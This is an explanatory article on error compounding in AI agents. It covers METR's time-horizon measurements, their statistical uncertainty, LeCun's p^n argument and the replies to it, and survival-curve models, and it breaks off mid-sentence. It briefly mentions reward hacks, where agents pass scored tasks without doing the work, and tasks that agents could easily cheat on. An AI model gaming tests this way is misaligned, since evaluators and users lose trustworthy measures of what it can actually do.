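# Error compounding and the reliability AI agents need to operate without supervision

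## What 50 and 80 percent time horizons measure

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to take many actions in a row towards a goal. Each action or decision is a step, and one full attempt at a task is a run. Error compounding is the build-up of mistakes during a run. Each step is another chance to go wrong, and an early mistake can spoil later work. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, its errors are independent and it never repairs one, it has only about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. This matters most when an agent works unsupervised, meaning that no human checks or corrects its work along the way. Some people conclude from this calculation that agents need to be far more reliable before anyone can leave them alone for long. Others reply that agents, like people, notice and fix many of their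 own errors.

Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from measurements of agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it, at which a fitted statistical model predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR reports horizons at success rates of 50 and 80 percent and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

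### How METR builds a horizon

METR needs tasks for which it knows how long a person takes. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Sixty-six are very short tasks, 157 come from a larger collection called HCAST, and five are AI research optimisation problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

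To measure how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A typical task has about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. When a task has no valid human time, because nobody succeeded or nobody tried, METR uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian count 29 percent of tasks in this group.

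The agent then attempts each task in several independent runs, usually six to eight. A scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools and returns their results, lets the agent take many steps, up to a limit on time and tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). The scorer marks each run pass or fail. METR also searches for reward hacks, runs in which the agent passed without doing the work, and human reviewers decide how to rescore them.

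Each run is marked pass or fail as a whole. An agent can make ten mistakes and still pass if it repairs them all, but it may fail because of a single mistake it overlooks. A time horizon therefore already reflects the agent's ability to notice and repair its own errors without human help, and it doesn't directly give an error rate per step. Pass-or-fail marking also treats all failures alike, so a program with a missing feature and a program that destroys its user's data would both count as a fail.

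From these marks METR fits a curve for each model, with success on one axis and the logarithm of task length on the other. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that runs from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. For a task of length t, the predicted chance of success p is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where the fit chooses h and β to match the agent's record as closely as possible. The first of these, h, is the length at which the agent has an even chance, which makes it the 50 percent horizon. The second, β, is the slope, and it governs how fast success falls away as tasks get longer. Large families of similar tasks get less weight per task, so that twenty variants of one problem do not dominate the result.

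### The formula, and Claude Opus 4.6

The curve is easier to handle in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Rearranging the equation gives

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the 50 percent horizon is h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80 percent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on the slope, β. With a slope of 1, the 50 percent horizon is four times the 80 percent horizon, and a flatter curve makes the ratio larger.

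Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, has a wide gap between its 50 and 80 percent horizons. In a March 2026 research note, METR put its 50 percent horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon is a little over one hour. METR's first estimates, from February, were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, but a penalty term had mistakenly flattened all the fitted curves slightly, which lengthened the 50 percent horizons of strong models and generally shortened 80 percent horizons. A slope of about 0.6 fits the corrected pair. At that slope, the 50 percent horizon is 4^(1/0.6), or about 10.1, times the 80 percent horizon, so a 50 percent horizon of 719 minutes implies an 80 percent horizon of roughly 71 minutes. With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

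So the same agent has a horizon of twelve hours for a user who can tolerate failure half the time, and about one hour for a user who can tolerate it a fifth of the time.

Part of the reason for the flat slope is that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 as though it had passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50 percent horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Using other reasonable curves also changes both horizons, and METR found that most of these curves lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models.

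Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon without assuming a logistic curve. They let p(t) be an agent's average success rate over the tasks in a given population with human length t. If success falls steadily as tasks get longer, the horizon at success rate q is the human length at which p(t) equals q. A horizon therefore depends on both the agent and the population of tasks, and the same agent can have very different horizons on different kinds of work.

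### What a horizon is not

METR explains on its methods page that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. A common misreading is that it measures how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error, and they need to look up less. A task that takes a person twelve hours might therefore take an agent an hour or two. The human time also doesn't determine how many steps the agent takes, so calculating success per task from error per step requires a separate estimate of the number of steps.

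A 50 percent horizon of twelve hours means that an agent's success rate averages 50 percent over twelve-hour tasks, not that it has an even chance on each one. It may pass some of them every time and fail others every time.

METR also restricts what counts as a long task. It treats solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on the problems in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The restriction matters for unsupervised operation because much of the work people would like to hand over is repetitive. An agent that processes invoices for a month faces thousands of short tasks in a row, and a long time horizon doesn't guarantee that it will get through all of them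 without a serious mistake.

The tasks are also self-contained and well specified, with results that a program can check, whereas most paid work involves other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that a program can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The professionals who set METR's human times start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and probably take longer than someone who already knows it. Eight hours on METR's scale is therefore probably less than a day's work for an experienced member of a team. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

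### Current figures

By spring 2026 the best models had nearly exhausted the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has no task longer than 30 hours. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out on 20 November. Its full title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

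The leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among them, have now reached tasks that take a human about a work week, according to a report by the news outlet The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also writes that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

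Time horizons used to grow more slowly, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in METR's original data. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The November figure, about 110 days, lies between the two. Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. When METR moved from its first suite of 170 tasks to the 228 in *Time Horizon 1.1*, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. These changes alone made the trend steeper.

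*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected METR horizons at 80 percent success with horizons implied by internal data from OpenAI and Google. Naam, an author and investor, projected the METR horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The projections were 33 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon for Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, so the projected METR horizons would be roughly nine and six hours.

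Naam concludes that the famous charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. The hours in this comparison are projections, not METR measurements. Given METR's own caveats, a large gap is to be expected, because tidy tasks with automatic scoring are easier for agents than work that depends on years of shared context. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original suite. The ratio of 33 or 41 is a rough guess at how much the charts overstate practical ability. There is little dispute that they do overstate it, most of all for work where agents get poor feedback.

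### How uncertain the numbers are

Long tasks are expensive to time, so test suites include few of them. METR expected 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 to take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Faisal reports that human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates.

The shortage widens METR's confidence intervals. To compute an interval, METR repeatedly draws task families at random from its suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It refits the curve to each sample and measures how much the horizon varies. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval for Opus 4.6 that is far wider than those for earlier models. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the twelve-hour figure literally.

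| Model | 50 percent horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end divided by lower end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3.3 | METR |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | 2.7 | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 4.1 | METR |
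| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 4.3 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 | Cotra |

METR's figures in the table date from January 2026, before the fitting mistake was corrected. The correction lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to a fifth.

A few tasks can change an estimate substantially. About 15 percent of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems. When METR excluded the public tasks, the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had scored so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate and takes the drop as a sign of how noisy estimates from a small set of tasks are.

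METR's intervals don't account for error in the human times. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several people's attempts reduces the error in measured times, but this isn't possible for tasks that no one has completed.

Such noise biases the horizon as well as making it less precise. The tasks with the longest labels are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated. An agent that solves a task labelled 20 hours may have solved one that really takes 10, which makes its 50 percent horizon too long. The 80 percent horizon comes out too short, because a task labelled one hour that really takes four produces failures near the one-hour mark. METR tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the task lengths, measuring how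 the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For frontier models, the correction shortened the 50 percent horizon by perhaps 30 percent, with anything from no change to a 60 percent cut still possible, and lengthened the 80 percent horizon by perhaps 20 percent.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals by 14 percent. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, since a task that some professionals fail is harder than the successful professionals' times suggest. The largest effect, a shift in every horizon by a factor of 2.3, would occur if METR's professionals were all faster or slower than the typical expert by as much as individuals differ from one another.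 Doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate.

This makes the trend more trustworthy than any single horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals little more than four months of progress, which hardly matters to a forecaster looking several years ahead. But someone deciding today whether to leave an agent alone with a four-hour job needs to know the horizon itself, and a factor of 2.3 could change that decision.

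The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures and compared it with the human time. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

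### Why METR reports no 99 percent horizon

An 80 percent success rate is too low for many uses. The formula can also produce a 99 percent horizon, but METR does not publish one, partly because measuring it would require too many tasks. An agent at its 99 percent horizon fails once in a hundred runs, so 500 runs at about that length would yield around five failures, too few to locate the horizon with any precision. The tasks would also have to be very short, and short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to time people reliably on them.

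METR is also concerned that a 99 percent horizon would depend heavily on choices in the analysis and on faults in the tasks. For Opus 4.6, raising the slope in the formula from 0.6 to 0.7 triples the 99 percent horizon, from about 20 seconds to about one minute, but moves the 80 percent horizon only from 71 minutes to 99. The slope is uncertain, and a few odd failures on easy tasks are enough to shift it.

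Faulty tasks are also a real possibility. In preparing Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of its 170 existing tasks and updated 53 others, generally because a description was confusing, a scoring program had errors or an agent could easily cheat. A few bad tasks make little difference at a success rate of 50 percent. But if one task in a hundred is impossible to pass, even a perfect agent will score only 99 percent, and all its measured failures will be due to faulty tasks.

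METR expects the true 99 percent horizon to have followed a similar trend to the 50 and 80 percent horizons, because those two trends are so alike. This expectation is about how fast the 99 percent horizon grows and doesn't include a figure for its current length.

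## The argument that small errors compound, premise by premise

The case against leaving agents alone for long periods has six premises:

1. Operating for a long time means taking many steps.
2. Every step carries some chance of an error.
3. That chance is the same at every step, and errors are independent, so an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely.
4. The agent does not repair its errors.
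5. One unrepaired error ruins the whole run.
6. No human steps in.

If all six premises hold, an agent's chance of success shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, so an agent working unsupervised for long enough will almost certainly fail. This conclusion follows logically from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### From step accuracy to length

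Let p be the chance that an agent gets a single step right. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, the chances multiply. If nobody repairs errors and any error is ruinous, the run succeeds only when all n steps go right, so

success = p^n

To find the length at which success falls to some rate s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. That gives n ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

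H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where H is the horizon in steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state the formula in this form and round H up to a whole step. This horizon counts steps, whereas METR's are in human working time.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50 percent success | Steps at 80 percent success | Steps at 99 percent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
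| 99 percent | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9 percent | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99 percent | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, ln(p) is close to minus the error rate, so the 50 percent horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the horizon ten times longer. The 80 percent horizon is about 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, whatever the step accuracy.

A step can be any size, even a week's work. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of getting each week's work right, which is about where the leading models now stand, its chance of getting all fifty weeks of a fifty-week project right is 2^−50, or about one in 1.1 quadrillion. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to METR's data and gives a two-day example, in which an agent with a 50 percent chance of getting Monday's work right has a 25 percent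 chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

A more reliable agent can still be unlikely to complete fifty clean weeks. At 80 percent per week, the chance is about one in 70,000, and at 90 percent it is one in 194. An even chance requires 98.6 percent per week. A 90 percent chance requires the fiftieth root of 0.9, or about 99.8 percent per week, which means one bad week in roughly nine years.

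### How much each assumption matters

The pessimistic conclusion doesn't require a constant error rate, though assuming one simplifies the formula. The chance of a flawless run is always the chance of getting the first step right, times the chance of getting the second right given that the first was, and so on. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. If it never drops below some positive floor, however low, the chance of success falls toward zero at least exponentially as the number of steps grows. With a floor of one in a million per step, the chance of success is below 37 percent after a million steps.

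The chance of success approaches zero as the number of steps grows unless the hazard rate keeps falling quickly. If the hazard rate is 1/(k + 1) at step k, the chance of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), which still goes to zero, though much more slowly than p^n. If it is 1/(k + 1)², the chance of success levels off at one half, so the agent has an even chance of never failing. An agent's hazard rate might fall like this as it learns its way around a project, but it would have to keep falling for as long as the agent worked.

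The share of flawless runs depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent error rate at each of 100 steps, averaged over many runs. If errors are independent, 37 percent of runs are flawless. If all the errors fall in 1 percent of runs, where every step fails, the other 99 percent are flawless. If every run contains exactly one error, none are flawless. Clustering is more plausible than perfectly even spreading because some tasks are harder than others, so the formula probably understates the share of flawless runs for a given average error rate.

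Allowing repair changes the result most. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes real systems. The post instead models an agent that is either on course or off course. At each step, an agent on course has a chance e of going wrong, and an agent off course has a chance r of recovering. In the long run, the agent is on course a fraction r/(e + r) of the time, which is 91 percent if e is 1 percent and r is 10 percent. The agent therefore has about a 91 percent chance of being on course after 1,000 steps, compared with one in 23,000 if it could not recover from errors.

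So an agent doesn't need to be nearly perfect at each step if it can find its mistakes at a reasonable rate. But Miranda's model assumes that recovery is always possible. If the agent can't recover from even a small share of errors, the exponential decline returns, though at a slower rate.

### Imitation learning

A version of the argument comes from research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. The recordings cover only situations the expert encountered. A learner that makes a mistake can land in a situation the expert never met, where it has nothing to copy and is more likely to make another mistake.

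When a learner does not recover from a mistake, the expected number of wrong steps can grow faster than the length of the task. Suppose the learner goes wrong with probability ε at each step and, in the worst case, gets every later step wrong too. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is at most tε. Summed over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most εT(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of the length. A learner that recovers at once makes εT errors on average. With ε at 0.1 percent and 100 steps, the learner that never recovers makes about five wrong steps on average, and the one that recovers at once makes 0.1.

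Stéphane Ross and colleagues published a remedy called DAgger in 2011. The learner acts, the expert labels the situations the learner reaches with the action it should have taken, and these examples go into the training data. The learner can then learn to recover from mistakes as well as avoid them.

*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a commenter called Razied who applies this reasoning to language models. A model trained on human writing treats the text in front of it as human writing, even when it wrote some of it. Razied's example is a chess commentary in which ChatGPT writes that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't contain this kind of mistake. The model then continues as though the capture had happened, which takes the text further from anything in its training data. Teaching it to recover would require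 an enormous collection of its own mistakes followed by corrections, and Razied doubted anyone would assemble one.

This gives a reason to expect errors to go unrepaired, which the formula p^n only assumes. It also contradicts the assumption that errors are independent, because here one error makes the next more likely. That dependence doesn't improve the agent's chance of success, since p^n already counts a task as failed after the first error.

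But Razied also said that the problem applies only to systems that learn by pure imitation, and developers no longer train models that way. Sinha and colleagues note that developers once relied on human demonstrations to refine a language model but can now use rewards alone. When a model practises a task and is rewarded for the right result, it makes mistakes during training and can earn the reward by correcting them. It can therefore learn to recover without anyone compiling the collection that Razied thought impossible.

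### LeCun's case against language models

The best-known form of the argument comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. He presented it on 24 March 2023 at a New York University debate titled *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* He directed it at autoregressive language models, which produce one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it.

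The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err") reproduces the posts in which LeCun set out the argument just afterwards. He describes all possible sequences of tokens as a tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. If e is the probability that any one token takes the model out of the smaller tree, an answer n tokens long is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is p^n with tokens as the steps. LeCun wrote that training can reduce e but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely", and that a solution would require models that are as fluent as today's but not autoregressive.

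A year later, in the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) showed the formula on a slide where he called autoregressive models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He described the redesign that March in an interview published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The system would search for a good answer in an abstract internal form, scoring candidates as it went, before turning the result into words.

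In the same interview, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether a model might be drawn toward the truth, since true statements are presumably common in its training data. LeCun said no, because developers can train a model on perhaps 80 percent of the questions people ask, but that training still covers only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. He said that replacing a few words of a prompt with words from another language could turn a fine answer into nonsense.

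This answer explains why a model might make errors on unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't show that the model can't return to the truth afterward, which was Fridman's question. To connect the two, LeCun would need to add the point from imitation learning that a model's own mistakes put it in unfamiliar situations. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) calls Fridman's objection "completely reasonable" in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

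The formula also requires a very low error rate when each token counts as a step. Miranda calculates that an error rate of 1 percent per token halves the chance of a correct answer every 70 tokens or so, and a rate of 0.1 percent halves it every 700, which is about a page of English. A model that writes correct programs many pages long must either have an error rate far below 0.1 percent or recover from its errors, and we can't tell which from its success alone.

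### The early replies

One commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* calls LeCun "trivially wrong" because inner monologue works. In an inner monologue, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It can reach a wrong result partway through and then correct it, so its chance of ending up wrong rises and then falls. In LeCun's formula, that chance can only rise with length.

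Another commenter accepted this as a point about factual errors but defended a different claim, which treats human writing and a model's writing as two slightly different random processes. A human would then be about e^(−τn) times as likely to write a typical n-token passage from the model as a typical human passage of the same length, where τ depends on how much the two processes differ. The commenter concluded that the longer the model writes, the further it gets from the text it learned from, and the more it has to generalise to stay coherent.

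The post's author replied that such a gap appears almost whenever one multiplies probabilities over many tokens, and that it doesn't mean the text stops making sense. Two competent novelists would also drift apart, since neither would be likely to write the other's book. The drift matters only if it makes the model's next move worse, which the calculation does not establish.

Others pointed out that evolution and science are also long processes full of errors, and that natural selection and experiment correct those errors. One noted that long documents tend to be modular, with later sections depending less and less on the details of earlier ones. If so, an early error need not affect later sections.

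The commenter who had used the chess example tried it again with GPT-4. The model played decent, legal chess for about 30 moves, then lost track of the board and suggested three illegal moves. The commenter came to think that models would be able to sustain some abilities over longer outputs than others. Grammar might never break down, because the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, from which a model can learn to recover. Scientific papers should be much harder, because scientists do most of their thinking in private and leave few examples of mistakes being corrected.

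Mathematics should have been hard for autoregressive models for the same reason, and LeCun's Harvard slides listed it among the things they were not good for, along with reasoning, planning and tool use. It has turned out to be one of their strengths. Mathematics and programming also have good verifiers, such as proof checkers and test suites, which check whether work is correct. Miranda thinks autoregressive models with a verifier should be compared with the same models without one, because a verifier lets the model discard a bad step and try again.

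### What LeCun says now

LeCun made the argument again at an NYU seminar on 10 September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The slide in LeCun (2025) is nearly the same as the one from Harvard, except that the formula now includes the words "assuming independence of errors".

The emphasis has since moved. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University on 1 April, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours. LeCun, who now runs the company AMI Labs, still regards language models as a dead end. According to Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

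In Seoul in October, LeCun gave a reason for the difference. According to IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald report, he said that next-word prediction works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most real-world information is much less predictable than language.

This objection is narrower than the one from 2023, which applied to any sufficiently long output on any subject. The new objection concerns the size of the error rate in a particular kind of work. It leaves room for agents that operate for a long time on code or proofs, but it still counts against leaving a household robot unsupervised for a week.

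### The same formula as a reason for optimism

Like LeCun, Sinha and colleagues assume that step accuracy is constant and independent and that the agent does not correct itself, but they draw a hopeful conclusion, that small improvements in accuracy also compound. Raising step accuracy from 50 to 80 percent lengthens the 50 percent horizon, the number of steps an agent can complete half the time, from one to about three. The much smaller gain from 99 to 99.9 percent lengthens it from 69 steps to 693.

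Progress on short tasks can therefore look stalled while the length of task an agent can manage grows exponentially. For the 50 percent horizon to be H steps, step accuracy has to be 2^(−1/H). Horizons of one, two, four, eight and sixteen steps need accuracies of 50, 71, 84, 92 and 96 percent, so each doubling takes a smaller gain than the last. A test that measures only single steps would show a curve flattening out near 100 percent, and someone who saw it might conclude that further investment was hardly worthwhile.

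Razied had looked at the same relationship and found it discouraging, because halving the error rate would be "a truly outstanding feat" yet "merely doubles" the length of coherent output. The disagreement is about how hard it is to halve an error rate, which algebra can't settle. Measured horizons are more informative. If the formula held, the doubling every 3.6 months that Faisal reports would mean error rates were also halving every 3.6 months.

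On those assumptions, an agent would need a 50 percent horizon of about 329 weeks to have a 90 percent chance of fifty clean weeks. An agent with a one-week horizon is between eight and nine doublings short of this, or about two and a half years at the current pace. Almost certain failure at the fifty-week job would therefore be temporary, though this relies on the trend continuing far beyond any task that anyone has measured.

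Sinha and colleagues use the formula as an illustration and don't claim its assumptions are true. In their experiments, step accuracy fell as tasks went on.

### Which premises are matters of fact

Experiments can show whether error rates stay constant, whether errors are independent and how often agents repair them. The answers may vary by model and kind of work. The people who deploy the agent decide whether a human steps in. The other premises depend partly on how "error" and "failure" are defined.

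In LeCun's argument, the meaning of the error rate e depends on which texts the tree of correct answers contains. Suppose a model writes down a wrong intermediate result, corrects it, and finishes with the right answer. If the tree contains only flawless texts, the model left it, and e is the rate of ordinary mistakes, which may be common but need not spoil the answer. If the tree contains every text that ends in the right answer, the model never left it, and e is the rate of mistakes from which the model can't recover. Those may be thousands of times rarer, and counting ordinary mistakes won't reveal how rare. The argument is most alarming when e is the rate of ordinary mistakes but every mistake is treated as unrecoverable.

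Researchers' measurements differ in the same way. Sinha and colleagues count a task as completed only if the model makes no mistakes, so a task with a repaired error still counts as a failure. METR scores the final result, so a repaired error does not lower the score. A step accuracy measured by the stricter standard would therefore underestimate METR's horizons.

The definition of failure matters most over long periods. If weeks are again independent, the agent with an even chance of success on each week's work has a one in 1.1 quadrillion chance of fifty good weeks in a row, but a 94 percent chance of at least twenty good weeks out of fifty. The first figure applies if each week's work builds on the last, as in a long proof, and nobody goes back to fix a bad week. If the agent instead answers customers' questions and starts afresh every Monday, a bad week spoils only that week's work, and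 its employer can expect about 25 good weeks a year.

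## What a measured horizon implies for longer tasks and higher reliability

Someone who knows that an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours often needs a different number, such as the length of task it can complete 99 percent of the time or its chance of finishing a job that would take a person ten weeks. Both lie outside the range where METR has good data, so estimating either one requires assuming a shape for the curve that relates task length to success. That shape depends on whether the agent's failure rate stays constant during a task.

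### Survival curves and hazard rates

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine part's failure. The survival curve, S(t), gives the share of a group for which the event has not happened by time t. For an agent, S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t to complete.

With time in place of steps, the hazard rate is the rate at which the survivors fail:

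hazard rate at t = −S′(t) / S(t)

where S′(t) is the slope of the survival curve. If 1,000 machines are running at the start of an hour and 20 of them stop during it, the hazard rate is about 2 percent per hour. A constant hazard rate gives an exponential survival curve, like the decay of a radioactive element. A falling one gives a curve that drops quickly and then flattens, because whatever gets through the early period tends to last. Things that wear out have a rising hazard rate.

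In METR's data, each task has a single length, and the scorer records only whether the run passed at the end. The data don't follow a run over time, as an engineer can by watching one machine for a thousand hours. Treating the results as a survival curve therefore assumes that a four-hour task is like the first four hours of an eight-hour task.

### Ord's half-life model

In May 2025, Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

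S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50 percent horizon. In this model h is also the agent's half-life, the task length over which its chance of success halves. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds at 90 percent of one-hour tasks should therefore succeed at 81 percent of two-hour tasks and 66 percent of four-hour tasks.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

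horizon at p = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, as in the calculation with independent steps. The 90 percent horizon is about a seventh of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the horizon by ten.

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's original results and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the half-life model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering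 from earlier mistakes. He also noted that an agent with a constant hazard rate is as likely to fail in the next hour after ten hours of successful work as it was at the start, which would be surprising in something that reasons.

Under the model, the 50 percent horizon is about 70 times as long as the 99 percent horizon, so the 99 percent horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50 percent horizon does. Using METR's original doubling time of seven months, Ord put the delay at about four years. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports, the delay would be 22 months, and each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, would take another year.

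Later models fit less well. For Claude Opus 4.6, a half-life of 11 hours 59 minutes implies an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes, but METR's figure is a little over one hour.

### The Weibull curve and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, the standard next step up from the exponential in survival analysis. One way to write it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

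The new number, k, is the shape parameter, and the hazard rate is proportional to t^(k−1). If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. The hazard rate rises with length if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. When k is 0.6, each doubling of length cuts the hazard rate by 24 percent.

Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model. Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in February 2026, that this had changed his mind. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He now thinks agents do better than his half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

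According to Ord, the values cluster around 0.6, are even lower for humans, and have changed little over time. Progress has come from changes in the curve's other parameter, which lower the hazard rate by the same proportion at every task length. A newer model's curve therefore looks like an older model's curve stretched towards longer tasks. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception, because its 50 percent horizon was very long but its 80 percent horizon was only average, which suggests a flatter curve. However, its estimated shape was similar to the other models'. Ord called himself "pretty puzzled" and suggested that the data for any one model may be too noisy.

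The agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it seems. The models attempted largely the same tasks, so any feature of the tasks that flattens one model's curve will tend to flatten the others too.

### One agent, three curves

Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. Under the exponential curve, its 99 percent horizon is

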